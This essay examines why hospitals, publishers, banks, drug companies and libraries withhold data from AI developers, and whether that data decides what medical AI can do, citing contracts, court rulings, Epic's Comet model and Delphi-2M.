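A hospital that refuses to share its archive may still buy AI products that handle patient information every day. Under Sheba Medical Center's agreement with OpenAI, the hospital can add its clinical protocols and policy documents so that ChatGPT's answers follow its approved standards. The hospital also gets early access to OpenAI's newest models for research, according to i24NEWS's *Israeli hospital partners with OpenAI in hospital's first international AI deployment* (2026).

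Sheba announced that OpenAI's models will not be trained on its data. Pennic's report on the agreement also mentions "zero-data-retention", which normally means that the supplier doesn't store what staff enter after producing an answer. If the contract matches these descriptions, OpenAI gained a customer and good publicity but no right to train its models on Sheba's patient data.

Developers sometimes offer hospitals early access to a product in return for training data. Under the deal, Sheba got early access without supplying any data, so a hospital in a similar position has little reason to trade its data for early access.

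Clinicians can also adopt tools before their hospital has agreed to anything. Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, cut off OpenEvidence, a tool that searches medical research to answer doctors' questions, after a physician entered information from more than 100 patient records. Monument's chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, faced objections after restricting the tool, ICT&health reports. Entering a record into a tool doesn't mean that the developer trained on that record. But without a contract, Monument had less control over what happened to the information than Cedars-Sinai or Mount Sinai, which signed agreements with OpenEvidence.

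ICT&health cites a study in *JAMA* of 271 million queries that 952,008 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026, or about 285 each. About a third of the physicians' questions were about treatment and patient management, and 13.9 percent were about diagnosis. A company with access to such queries can learn a good deal about what puzzles doctors but much less about which answers were right, because the study could not determine how often clinicians followed the advice or whether patients did better as a result.

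When a hospital does sign a contract, a simple promise not to train on "customer data" may leave several gaps:

- The contract may define customer data so that it excludes de-identified data. The supplier could then remove the names from a million notes and train on what remained.
- Corrections may count as feedback that belongs to the supplier. When a doctor fixes an AI scribe's draft, the draft and the corrected version together make a very useful training example.
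- The ban may cover the supplier but not the company whose model it uses, or the other way round.
- The supplier may have to delete the records when the contract ends but be allowed to keep any model it has already trained.
- The supplier may be able to change its terms by posting a new version online.

Some suppliers need a little of this freedom to fix dangerous errors. If a scribe keeps mishearing a drug's name, for example, its maker has to examine some real errors to correct the problem. A hospital could allow that while forbidding the supplier to use recordings for other products. Many hospitals will be able to raise the subject when they update their contracts with the companies that handle their records, and the new HIPAA rule gives them extra time to update qualifying contracts.

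### Brokers and insurers' claims

To get paid, hospitals have to tell insurers what care they provided. Each claim lists the patient's diagnoses, the procedures or drugs, the dates and the charges, so the insurer has a record of the patient's care that the hospital can't withhold. Claims also cover every hospital and pharmacy that billed the same insurer, so they can show what happened after a patient went elsewhere.

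Many other companies handle this information on its way to the insurer or sell it afterwards. Pharmacies have long sold prescription records to data companies, including IMS Health, which later became part of IQVIA. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of records showing which doctors prescribed which drugs. A developer can license de-identified records from a broker without asking any hospital. HIPAA doesn't stop the developer from training on them, but the licence might, since a broker that plans to build its own AI products has a reason to forbid training or charge more for it.

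States can also require insurers to report claims to a public database, and some do. The Supreme Court limited this power in 2016 in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual*, ruling that Vermont could not require data from health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical bills itself. These plans cover a large share of working Americans, so the state databases have big gaps unless employers volunteer the data.

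Insurance claims are a reasonable substitute for hospital records if a developer wants to predict costs, readmissions or which patients will stop taking a drug. They are much less useful for a diagnostic tool. A claim shows that a patient had a chest scan but doesn't include the scan, and it usually shows that she had a blood test without giving the result. Billing practices also affect which codes appear in a claim, as they affect the diagnosis lists in the Boston database.

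A developer can get more from claims by linking them to another source. Suppose one hospital agrees to supply its scans but doesn't know which patients later developed cancer, because many of them were treated elsewhere. The hospital and a claims broker each run the same software, which turns a patient's name, sex and date of birth into a code that is very hard to reverse. They then remove the names. If a code appears in both files, the developer can join the scan to the later cancer bills without learning who the patient is. This gives the developer the outcomes it needs without the agreement of the hospitals that treated the cancers, though it still needs one hospital to supply the scans. Under HIPAA's expert method, an expert must also assess the risk that patients could be identified from the joined file, since a scan combined with years of bills can identify a person even when neither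 file would alone.

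## Do banks, publishers and other institutions withhold data for the same reasons?

The reasons for withholding data are hard to separate in hospitals, because a hospital can face privacy law, loss of control, preparation costs, competition and the chance to sell the data all at once. Other institutions face only some of these. Publishers hold few private records and a drug company's chemical data describes no patients, yet both restrict access, so privacy is not the only reason to withhold data. Payment explains the behaviour of publishers and banks better than that of hospitals, while drug companies withhold data mostly because they fear their competitors.

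### Publishers and websites

AI developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that visit sites and copy what they find. A site's owner can list the crawlers that should stay away in a file called robots.txt, but developers can ignore it. Longpre and colleagues measured an early wave of these objections in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). In less than a year, owners had used robots.txt to restrict about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and in other large training collections. Sites' terms of service put some restriction on nearly 45 percent.

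These counts overstate some owners' opposition to AI. An owner can use robots.txt to admit or block a crawler, but not to admit only search engines, or only AI that credits its sources. An owner who would accept AI with credit may therefore block it altogether. Longpre and colleagues want a system that lets owners set such conditions.

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found that owners of the sites behind CommonPool, a collection of images and captions, used robots.txt mainly against AI crawlers. About 353,000 robots.txt files named the crawler of Common Crawl, the web archive from which CommonPool was built. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so the owners had probably added the rule after it copied their pages. Like UK Biobank, the owners could prevent further copying but could not recall copies already made.

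Some sites now use stronger barriers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for about a fifth of all sites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also started testing a system that lets site owners charge for each crawler visit.

Many of large publishers' refusals depend on price. News Corp licensed its journalism to OpenAI in 2024 for a reported $250 million over five years. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, after months of talks failed, then licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 for a reported $20 million or more a year. Reddit sells Google access to its users' posts and has sued Anthropic for allegedly taking them without a licence. These companies negotiated, turned to other buyers and signed when the terms suited them. None of the hospital deals clearly followed this pattern.

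For publishers, concerns about competition and price overlap. A reader who gets the news from a chatbot may never visit the newspaper's site, so a licence fee partly compensates the publisher for lost readers. Small sites rarely get an offer, so blocking AI crawlers may be their only option.

### What US courts have decided

Publishers can charge more if developers need their permission. US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

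In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence of harm, but he warned that such training would often be illegal.

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of almost 500,000 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The amount is a poor guide to the price of training data, because Anthropic was paying for how it had obtained the books. Judge Alsup had also ruled that buying printed books, scanning them and training on the scans was fair use. A publisher that refuses a licence may therefore still be unable to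 stop a developer from training on a copy it has bought. Hospitals differ in this respect because their records aren't sold to the public.

The Third Circuit reached the opposite result in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), ruling against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built an AI search engine for lawyers. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote the opinion, which was the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

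ROSS already had about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns, but it needed examples that matched a legal question to the passages that answered it. Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, had written headnotes that came very close to this. A headnote is a short statement of a point of law, linked to the passage it came from. ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based questions on thousands of headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked. The editors' matching gave the public opinions much of their value for training, just as a later diagnosis gives a scan much of its value.

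Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in this dispute, wrote in 2025 that ROSS had asked for a licence and that Thomson Reuters had refused because ROSS was a competitor. Neither patient privacy nor any similar concern played a role. Thomson Reuters also used the headnotes to train its own AI search tool. ROSS advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms switched. This is much clearer evidence of competitive withholding than anything known about a hospital and an AI developer.

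On 29 September 2026 the appeals court held that copyright protects the 2,243 headnotes covered by the ruling and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves stressed that ROSS had wanted to compete directly and that its purpose was highly similar, and she called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She also noted that ROSS's system only returned passages from existing opinions, so courts could still decide differently about AI that writes new text.

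Interest groups disagree about how far the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* reaches. Madigan (2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, which concern chatbots, were still pending in November 2026. A publisher that signs a licence before those suits end gives up the stronger position it would have if the plaintiffs won, but is protected if they lose.

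### Banks and the companies that connect to them

Banks resemble hospitals more closely, since they hold private records and have direct rivals. Intermediaries such as Plaid carry account data from banks to budgeting and payment apps, with the customer's approval. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, received 1.89 billion requests for this data in June 2025. Customers started only 13 percent of them, according to the bank's figures in Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). The rest reportedly helped app developers improve their products or prevent fraud, so many of them were the banking equivalent of secondary use.

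Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* reports that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, wanted outside companies to pay for access to customer data and to stop using it in ways the customer had not authorised. In September 2025 Plaid agreed to pay, according to Bloomberg's *Plaid to Pay JPMorgan for Customer Data Amid Industry Feud* (2025). By November the intermediaries behind more than 95 percent of data requests had agreed to pay the bank, Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025) reports.

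JPMorgan could have refused access but chose to charge for it, so price seems to have mattered a great deal. However, the contracts are secret and may also limit what apps do with the data. A fee for each request would also discourage unnecessary requests.

The size of the fees would help show whether JPMorgan was only recovering its costs. EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan’s ‘open banking’ fees are playing out* cites speculation that Plaid could pay up to $300 million a year, though the intermediaries reportedly negotiated the bank's prices down. Plaid accounted for 57 percent of intermediary activity in June 2025. If that means 57 percent of requests, $300 million would be about 2 cents per request. Regulators had estimated that complying with a federal data-sharing rule would cost up to $47 million a year. A fee close to $300 million from one intermediary would be hard to explain as cost recovery,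 but nobody outside the negotiations knows the real figure.

The federal rule would have banned these fees. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates how financial companies treat customers, issued it in October 2024 under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act. When a customer asked, a bank would have had to send data such as balances, transactions and upcoming bills to an authorised company. The CFPB reasoned that banks have an incentive to use fees to restrict access. Banking groups sued the day the rule was issued. Under new leadership, the CFPB first agreed with them that the rule was unlawful, then decided to rewrite it.

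In October 2025 a federal judge granted the banks' request to halt enforcement. His order in *Forcht Bank, N.A. v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky, 2025) depends largely on the meaning of "representative". The law gives a right to data to a customer or the customer's "agent, trustee, or representative". Agents and trustees have a duty of loyalty to the people they act for, and the judge thought that "representative" probably had a similar meaning, which would exclude an ordinary app company. He also found that the CFPB had probably failed to consider how the rule's provisions, taken together, would affect data security.

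Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) says the old rule now "exists on paper, but not in practice". The CFPB had sent a replacement proposal for White House review by early August 2026, but its contents were not public, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* reports that one possible compromise would let banks charge after a certain number of free requests.

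Even the 2024 rule would have done little to help a developer that wanted bank records for general AI training. One of the rule's main aims was to stop companies from collecting, using or keeping data they didn't need for the service the customer had requested.

Banks have been stricter with AI agents, which can act for a customer as well as read data. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Dimon said JPMorgan would not let just any outside agent into customers' accounts, because of the danger to customers and the bank. Other large banks are doing the same, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Loss of control is a good explanation here, since a tricked agent could send a customer's savings to a thief. But JPMorgan also has a commercial reason to restrict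 agents, since even an honest one could move the savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. If JPMorgan admits agents once they meet a published security standard, the loss-of-control explanation will look stronger.

### Drug companies

Drug companies have tested millions of chemical compounds, and the results could train models that predict which new compounds will work. Most of these results involve no patient records, so privacy law is seldom an obstacle. The companies keep the results secret because a rival could use them to learn which diseases they are working on, or to copy a promising compound before they have patented it.

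Drug companies will still train models together if each can keep its data in-house. In MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022, ten large drug companies used federated learning on results for more than 21 million compounds. All ten contributed to a common part of the model, but each kept private the part that made predictions for its own experiments, so the others could not see what it was testing for. Heyndrickx and colleagues (2023) report in *MELLODDY* that the joint models generally beat those the companies had trained alone. The improvement was largest for predicting a drug's safety and how the body absorbs and clears it. Every company wants to drop toxic compounds early, and a model that helps with this reveals little about which drug a company hopes to sell.

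The AI Structural Biology consortium works in a similar way on protein structures. Its members, which include AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda, are improving OpenFold3, an openly available model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how other molecules attach to them. Drug companies learn those shapes by experiment when they test how a compound binds to its target, and they rarely publish them all. Each member trains the model on its own structures behind its own security, and software from the company Apheris combines the results.

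These projects are good evidence that technology can get fierce competitors to share data. But each member also gets a model trained on the others' data. An AI developer that runs no experiments can't offer that, just as one with no patients can't offer hospitals what Epic's Cosmos does.

### Libraries

In June 2025 Harvard's library released the text of 983,004 books for AI training and research. The text contains about 242 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than 250 languages. Google had scanned the books in a project that began in 2006, and Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the release.

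Harvard had almost none of the usual reasons to withhold the books it released. The books were out of copyright, Harvard had no competing product to protect, and other organisations had paid for much of the work. Because so many obstacles were missing at once, the release alone can't show which matters most.

Harvard's library left about 93,000 of its 1,075,899 scanned volumes, or 9 percent, out of its release (Cargnelutti et al., 2025, *Institutional Books 1.0*). It released the volumes it had identified as being in the public domain. Both groups came from the same scanned collection, and the library had the same mission for both, so copyright is by far the most likely reason it treated them differently. Legal risk can therefore determine what an institution shares, at least when it wants to share and the law is fairly clear about what it can release. The US list of 18 identifiers to remove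 from patient records gives hospitals similar but weaker guidance, yet many still refuse to share records with those identifiers removed.

### Who gets the benefit?

Harvard is unusual in wanting to give data away. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) reports on two workshops in which 19 senior specialists discussed how AI is changing access to data. They repeatedly said that institutions have weak incentives to share, because the risks come at once while the benefits may never appear or may go to someone else. Mullainathan and Obermeyer make a similar argument about hospitals, but these specialists work on official statistics, trade, maps and open science.

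The workshops also covered data that institutions already publish. Crawlers can overload a public website built for human readers, and its owner pays for the extra capacity while AI companies get much of the value. Some contributors now think openness invites others to take their work, and may respond by closing access. The specialists thought holders would share more readily if they could set conditions, monitor how others used the data and receive something in return. They also complained that there is no agreed way to value data, so a holder can't easily tell a fair offer from a bad one.

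Withholding data does not always keep it secret. A navigation app in Taiwan showed accurate countdowns for red lights, although the government had never released the timings. The company had worked them out from the movements of its users' cars.

The study is weaker evidence about how common these motives are. Zable and Verhulst chose participants for their seniority and variety, and say that the 19 people are not a representative sample. They include officials from several governments and staff of Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but nobody from a hospital, a commercial bank or a drug company. Several work for bodies that promote open data, and may be quicker than a bank executive to blame a refusal on poor incentives.

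### The sectors compared

The table gives rough judgments of how much each cause contributes to withholding. "Price" means that the holder would share for a better offer.

| Data holder | Legal risk | Loss of control | Competition | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Moderate, and often overestimated | Strong | Strong between hospitals, weaker towards developers | Little clear evidence |
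| Publishers and websites | Weak | Moderate, since anyone can buy or visit much of the material | Strong | Strong |
| Banks | Moderate | Strong for AI agents | Probably strong | Strong for intermediaries |
| Drug companies | Weak for chemical data | Strong | Strong | Weak; they want rivals' data more than money |
| Libraries | Strong for books in copyright | Weak | Weak | Weak |

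## Does the withheld data decide what the most capable AI can do?

Withholding data limits AI only if developers need it. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, already reason well about medicine without hospitals' private archives. The evidence so far suggests they are much worse at predicting what will happen to a particular patient without training on patient records. Learning to read scans and heart traces also takes real examples, though perhaps far fewer than the largest archives contain.

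### General medical reasoning

Much of what doctors learn by reading is in textbooks, journals and guidelines, which developers can get without asking a hospital. A 2026 abstract on Stanford Health Care's website reports that language models now score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but describes such exams as an inadequate test. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess reported that an OpenAI reasoning model had outperformed emergency doctors at diagnosis, according to Dose of AI's *The proof problem* (2026).

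Models do worse on some newer tests. Sina's *微软研究院打造的医疗AI"考场* (2026) reports that the best model got about 40 percent of the questions right on a medical benchmark that Microsoft Research published in June 2026. But this doesn't show that private records would raise the score, and newer models may already do better.

General models can also answer questions about a patient record that a hospital gives them. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. Llama 3.1, a general model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), beat MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter model tuned for medicine. Llama's larger size may explain part of the gap, but a general model with 30 billion parameters did about as well as the best of the larger models.

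There is less evidence from real care. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) warns that many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on narrow benchmarks or controlled evaluations. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported one of the larger field studies, which covered almost 40,000 visits and tested a tool built on GPT-4o, a general model. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the tool. The difference in how patients felt afterwards was small enough to be due to chance.

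### What Epic learned from 118 million patients

Comet, the model that Epic trained on Cosmos, is the largest attempt to predict patients' futures from pooled records. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. Most of them work at Epic, and others are at Microsoft and Yale.

The researchers selected 118 million adults whose records in Cosmos showed regular care. They turned each record into a timeline of events, such as diagnoses, test results, drug orders and procedures, with markers for the time between them. The timelines contained 115 billion events, encoded as 151 billion tokens. They did not include doctors' notes or images.

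Like England's paused Foresight model, Comet was trained to predict the next event in a patient's timeline. To estimate the risk of an event, it simulates many continuations of the timeline and counts how many include that event. If the patient returns to hospital in 12 of 60 simulations, the estimated risk is 20 percent.

Epic trained versions with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally predicted better. For a computing budget C, the best number of parameters (N) and of training tokens (D) followed these rules:

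N ∝ C^0.520 and D ∝ C^0.512

Ten times as much computing therefore calls for a model about 3.3 times as large, trained on about 3.3 times as many tokens. The best ratio was roughly 1,000 tokens per parameter, far more than language models need. The largest Comet model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, or about a dozen passes through the available records. At the same ratio, a model with 10 billion parameters would need more than 70 passes, and each additional pass usually teaches a model less. Even Epic could run short of patient data unless it adds other kinds of data.

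The team tested Comet on 78 tasks against models built for one task each. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random patient who had the outcome a higher risk than a random patient who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| What the models predicted | The largest Comet against the best single-task model, by AUROC |
|---|---|
| Return to hospital within 30 days | Better (0.770 against 0.717) |
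| Outcomes of type 2 diabetes | Better on most tasks |
| Outcomes of high blood pressure | As good or better on 6 of 10 |
| Attacks of a chronic illness, such as asthma | Better on 4 of 5 |
| First diagnosis of a new disease | Better on 1 of 6 |
| Heart disease and stroke in patients treated for high cholesterol | Worse on every diagnosis |

Comet did better on new diseases by another measure, which focuses on the rare patients who do fall ill, and had the best score on all six tasks. New diagnoses deserve particular attention because, as *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* points out, a model can score well by repeating old ones. For example, a patient with diabetes will probably have the same code at the next visit, which is easy to predict without AI.

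### What the Comet results leave open

These results are good evidence that Comet's design works, but much weaker evidence that the withheld data is irreplaceable, because the single-task models also learned from Cosmos, using up to 5 million patient histories per task. The team didn't include a general language model in the comparison. Its scaling experiments varied model size and training length, so they don't show how much the last 100 million patients added.

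The test patients were a random tenth of the same pool, so Comet may have benefited from record-keeping habits that don't exist elsewhere. Outsiders can't retrain it on fewer records to check, because they don't have access to Cosmos. Since February 2026, researchers at participating organisations have been able to try the model, now called Curiosity, in a virtual lab, according to Epic's *Comet*.

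Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that 20 health care organisations are validating Curiosity and that Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027. Researchers at Yale tried Curiosity on 3,000 emergency patients with abdominal pain, and it predicted hospital admission after a return visit better than a conventional model did.

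Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) places models of this kind roughly between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. It recommends that developers check that about 30 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent have the outcome. It also recommends testing models on very different populations and checking for shortcuts, such as relying on a discharge code instead of the illness.

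### Delphi-2M and the smaller alternative

A developer may not need a pool of data as large as Epic's. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that works in much the same way as Comet but was trained on data from 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers, less than 1 percent of the number of people in Comet's training data. Delphi-2M covers more than 1,000 diseases with only 2.2 million parameters.

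Delphi-2M predicted the next diagnosis with an average AUROC of about 0.76, which fell to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. The team then ran the model unchanged on the records of 1.93 million Danes. It scored 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on British volunteers, even though the Danish data had no information on smoking, drinking or weight. This is a stronger test of whether a model works elsewhere than any in the Comet paper. The two models' scores are not comparable because their tasks differed.

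Delphi-2M predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors already use, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test. When it simulated people's health from age 60, it got 17 percent of diagnoses right in the first year, compared with 12 to 13 percent for predictions based on age and sex alone.

UK Biobank gets much of its health information from GPs, hospitals and disease registries. Delphi-2M therefore shows that a developer can do without most hospitals' cooperation, but somebody still had to supply real medical histories. Gaps in those histories also affected the model. It predicted blood poisoning at eight times the rate in people who had any other hospital data as in people who had none, partly because hospitals make most of those diagnoses and some volunteers' hospital records were missing.

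Shmatko and colleagues also trained a version entirely on patient histories generated by Delphi-2M. It scored 0.74, only slightly below the original. An institution that refuses to release real records might agree to release generated ones, which would give developers most of the benefit for this kind of task, although someone must first train a model on real records to generate them.

### General models against models trained on records

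*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with 345 million parameters, trained on clinical text, substantially outperformed much larger general models that had only received instructions, on tasks such as finding information in notes. General models have since become good at reading records, but prediction has remained harder for them.

*ReMedi*, a paper from May 2026, tested how well Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could predict which patients would die. The model predicted death for almost everyone, so it identified 99.6 percent of the deaths but correctly identified only 0.8 percent of the survivors. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, fast model from 2025, so today's frontier models may do considerably better.

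The most direct comparison comes from NYU Langone, a health system in New York. For *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens from the health system's records and 627 billion from the internet. They then fine-tuned Lang1 and several general models, training them a little further on labelled examples of tasks such as predicting deaths, readmissions and refused insurance claims.

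After fine-tuning, a Lang1 model with 1 billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by about 4 to 7 AUROC points on a 100-point scale. It beat general models without fine-tuning, some of them 671 times its size, by anywhere from under 2 points to almost 24. So on at least one task, a model that wasn't trained on NYU's labelled examples came close.

The fine-tuned general models had also learned from NYU's records, but from far fewer of them, so the 4 to 7 points roughly measure what the bulk archive added once every model had some labelled examples. That gain is useful for a hospital, but it suggests that a developer with one cooperative partner could reach much of the same performance without a giant archive.

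General language knowledge helps with prediction too. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) adapted a language model to patient records and scored 0.887 at predicting deaths in intensive care. The score fell to 0.772 when bare codes replaced the descriptions of events. A model that reads "heart failure" can use what it learned about the condition from public text, whereas Comet started from scratch with codes. Combining Epic's records with a strong general model might therefore beat either alone, but developers without access to Cosmos can't try it.

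A developer may also need less data from a hospital that joins late. Fries (2025), a Stanford researcher, reports that adapting a model from one hospital to another can require up to 90 percent less training data from the second. The developer still needs some local records, as it would for the kidney model trained on American veterans.

### Scans and heart traces

Public text is a poor substitute for scans, because a written description of a tumour doesn't show a model what the tumour looks like. But some institutions have released large image collections. Beth Israel Deaconess, for instance, has made about 377,000 chest X-rays available to approved researchers.

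Tissue slides offer a better comparison, because Memorial Sloan Kettering's archive is so large. Virchow2, a successor to the model that Paige trained on the hospital's slides, learned from 3.1 million of them. In 2025 the AI company Kaiko reported that its model matched Virchow2 on average after training on about 12,000 public slides. Better training methods apparently made up for having roughly 1/260 as many slides.

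The tests mostly covered tasks such as recognising tissue and tumours. A model that predicts whether a cancer will return needs slides linked to years of follow-up, and public collections have far fewer of those slides. Smartwatch makers have the same problem with heart traces, because they usually don't find out which wearers had a blocked artery.

### Is public text running out?

Some people expect private data to matter more because developers are running out of public data. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032.

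Hospital records would be a modest addition to that supply. Comet's 151 billion tokens are about 0.05 percent of 300 trillion. Clinical notes contain more tokens, but even if all 310 health systems then in Cosmos each supplied as many as NYU Langone, the total would be about 25 trillion, or 8 percent. That estimate is probably too high, since NYU Langone is a large system. Clinical notes also contain a lot of repeated and automatically filled text, according to *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026).

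Trask and Strahm promise "a million times more data" in their essay, but file size is a misleading measure of how much a model can learn. One CT scan can take up as much space as hundreds of books but teach a model far less about the world.

OpenAI's models have improved faster at predicting text since early 2026, whereas progress should have slowed if scarce text were already holding back frontier models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the models' errors in predicting unseen material, measured before the later stages of training. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This evidence is not conclusive, because the test material was OpenAI's own computer code and the newer models may have trained on private or machine-written data.

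Better methods also reduce the need for more data. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in models' capabilities, and he can see figures that outsiders can't. According to an outside estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a sixth each year. Such estimates often count better-chosen training data as algorithmic progress, so they don't prove that data has stopped mattering.

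Private records may be more useful as a source of questions with known answers than as extra text. Frontier developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* describes a way to turn old records into such tasks. The model sees a patient's early notes and predicts what happens next, and the later notes contain the answer. OpenAI's open general model gpt-oss-120b predicted clinical events better after this training. Public text contains few complete patient histories, so withholding records could limit this method more than it limits ordinary training.

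### The power to test

A developer that can train a model without hospital records still needs them to find out whether it works. In the Harvard study, for example, OpenAI had built the model, but the researchers needed real emergency cases to compare it with doctors.

Testing takes far fewer records than training. Suppose a detector finds about 90 percent of cancers and a hospital wants to know the true figure to within 3 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The number of cancers it needs is

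n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384

If one scan in 200 shows cancer, a random sample would need about 77,000 scans to include 384 with cancer. A hospital that already knows which patients had cancer can pick 384 of their scans directly and add a set of healthy ones to measure false alarms.

Withholding data can make it more useful for testing AI models. If the test scans were public, a developer might have trained a model on them, and the model could score well because it had memorized them. A hospital can avoid that by running the developer's model on its own computers and reporting only the results.

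Many intensive care models appear to have stalled for lack of this kind of evidence. Researchers have published hundreds of them, but hospitals have used only a handful at the bedside, and even fewer models have gone through rigorous trials, according to *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness* (2026). In *The Oracle Problem*, Samuels (2026) compares medical AI to a student with perfect exam marks whom few patients would want in charge of their care. He wrote the essay with Protege, a data company that benefits if developers believe they need better medical data.

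A test on old records can't show everything a hospital needs to know. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) calls for tests that cover an agent's reasoning, safety and use of resources as well as its final answer. An agent that reached the right diagnosis after ordering five needless scans would pass a test that checked only its answer. To learn whether patients do better with the tool, a hospital would have to run a trial that randomly assigns which clinicians or patients get it.

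Data holders therefore have some power over who can test a model, but that power is spread fairly widely. As with training data, a developer that one hospital turns away can usually ask another, unless the disease is rare. A holder with its own product also has a conflict of interest. Epic's customers are testing Curiosity on records that Epic's competitors can't use to test their own models, which could give Epic an advantage even if a competitor's model is just as good.

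### An experiment that would settle it

An institution with a very large pool could measure how much the records add. It would take one strong general model whose developer allows further training, and make several copies:

- One copy would get no bulk training beyond what it already had.
- Another would train further on public medical text and open research data.
- The rest would train on the records of 10,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million patients, with the same amount of computing as the public-data copy.

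Every copy would then learn each task from the same small set of labelled examples, so that any remaining difference between copies came from the bulk data. The researchers would test the copies at hospitals outside the pool, on patients treated after the training records ended, and score new diagnoses separately from repeated ones. They would also test the copies on general medical questions. Studying scans would require a parallel experiment with an organization that holds them.

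If the scores stopped improving at about 1 million patients, dozens of large health systems could each supply enough records, so no single refusal would matter much. If the scores were still rising steeply at 100 million, only Epic and a few others could supply enough.

Epic could run this experiment on Cosmos, but it has little commercial reason to publish a result showing that 1 million patients are enough.
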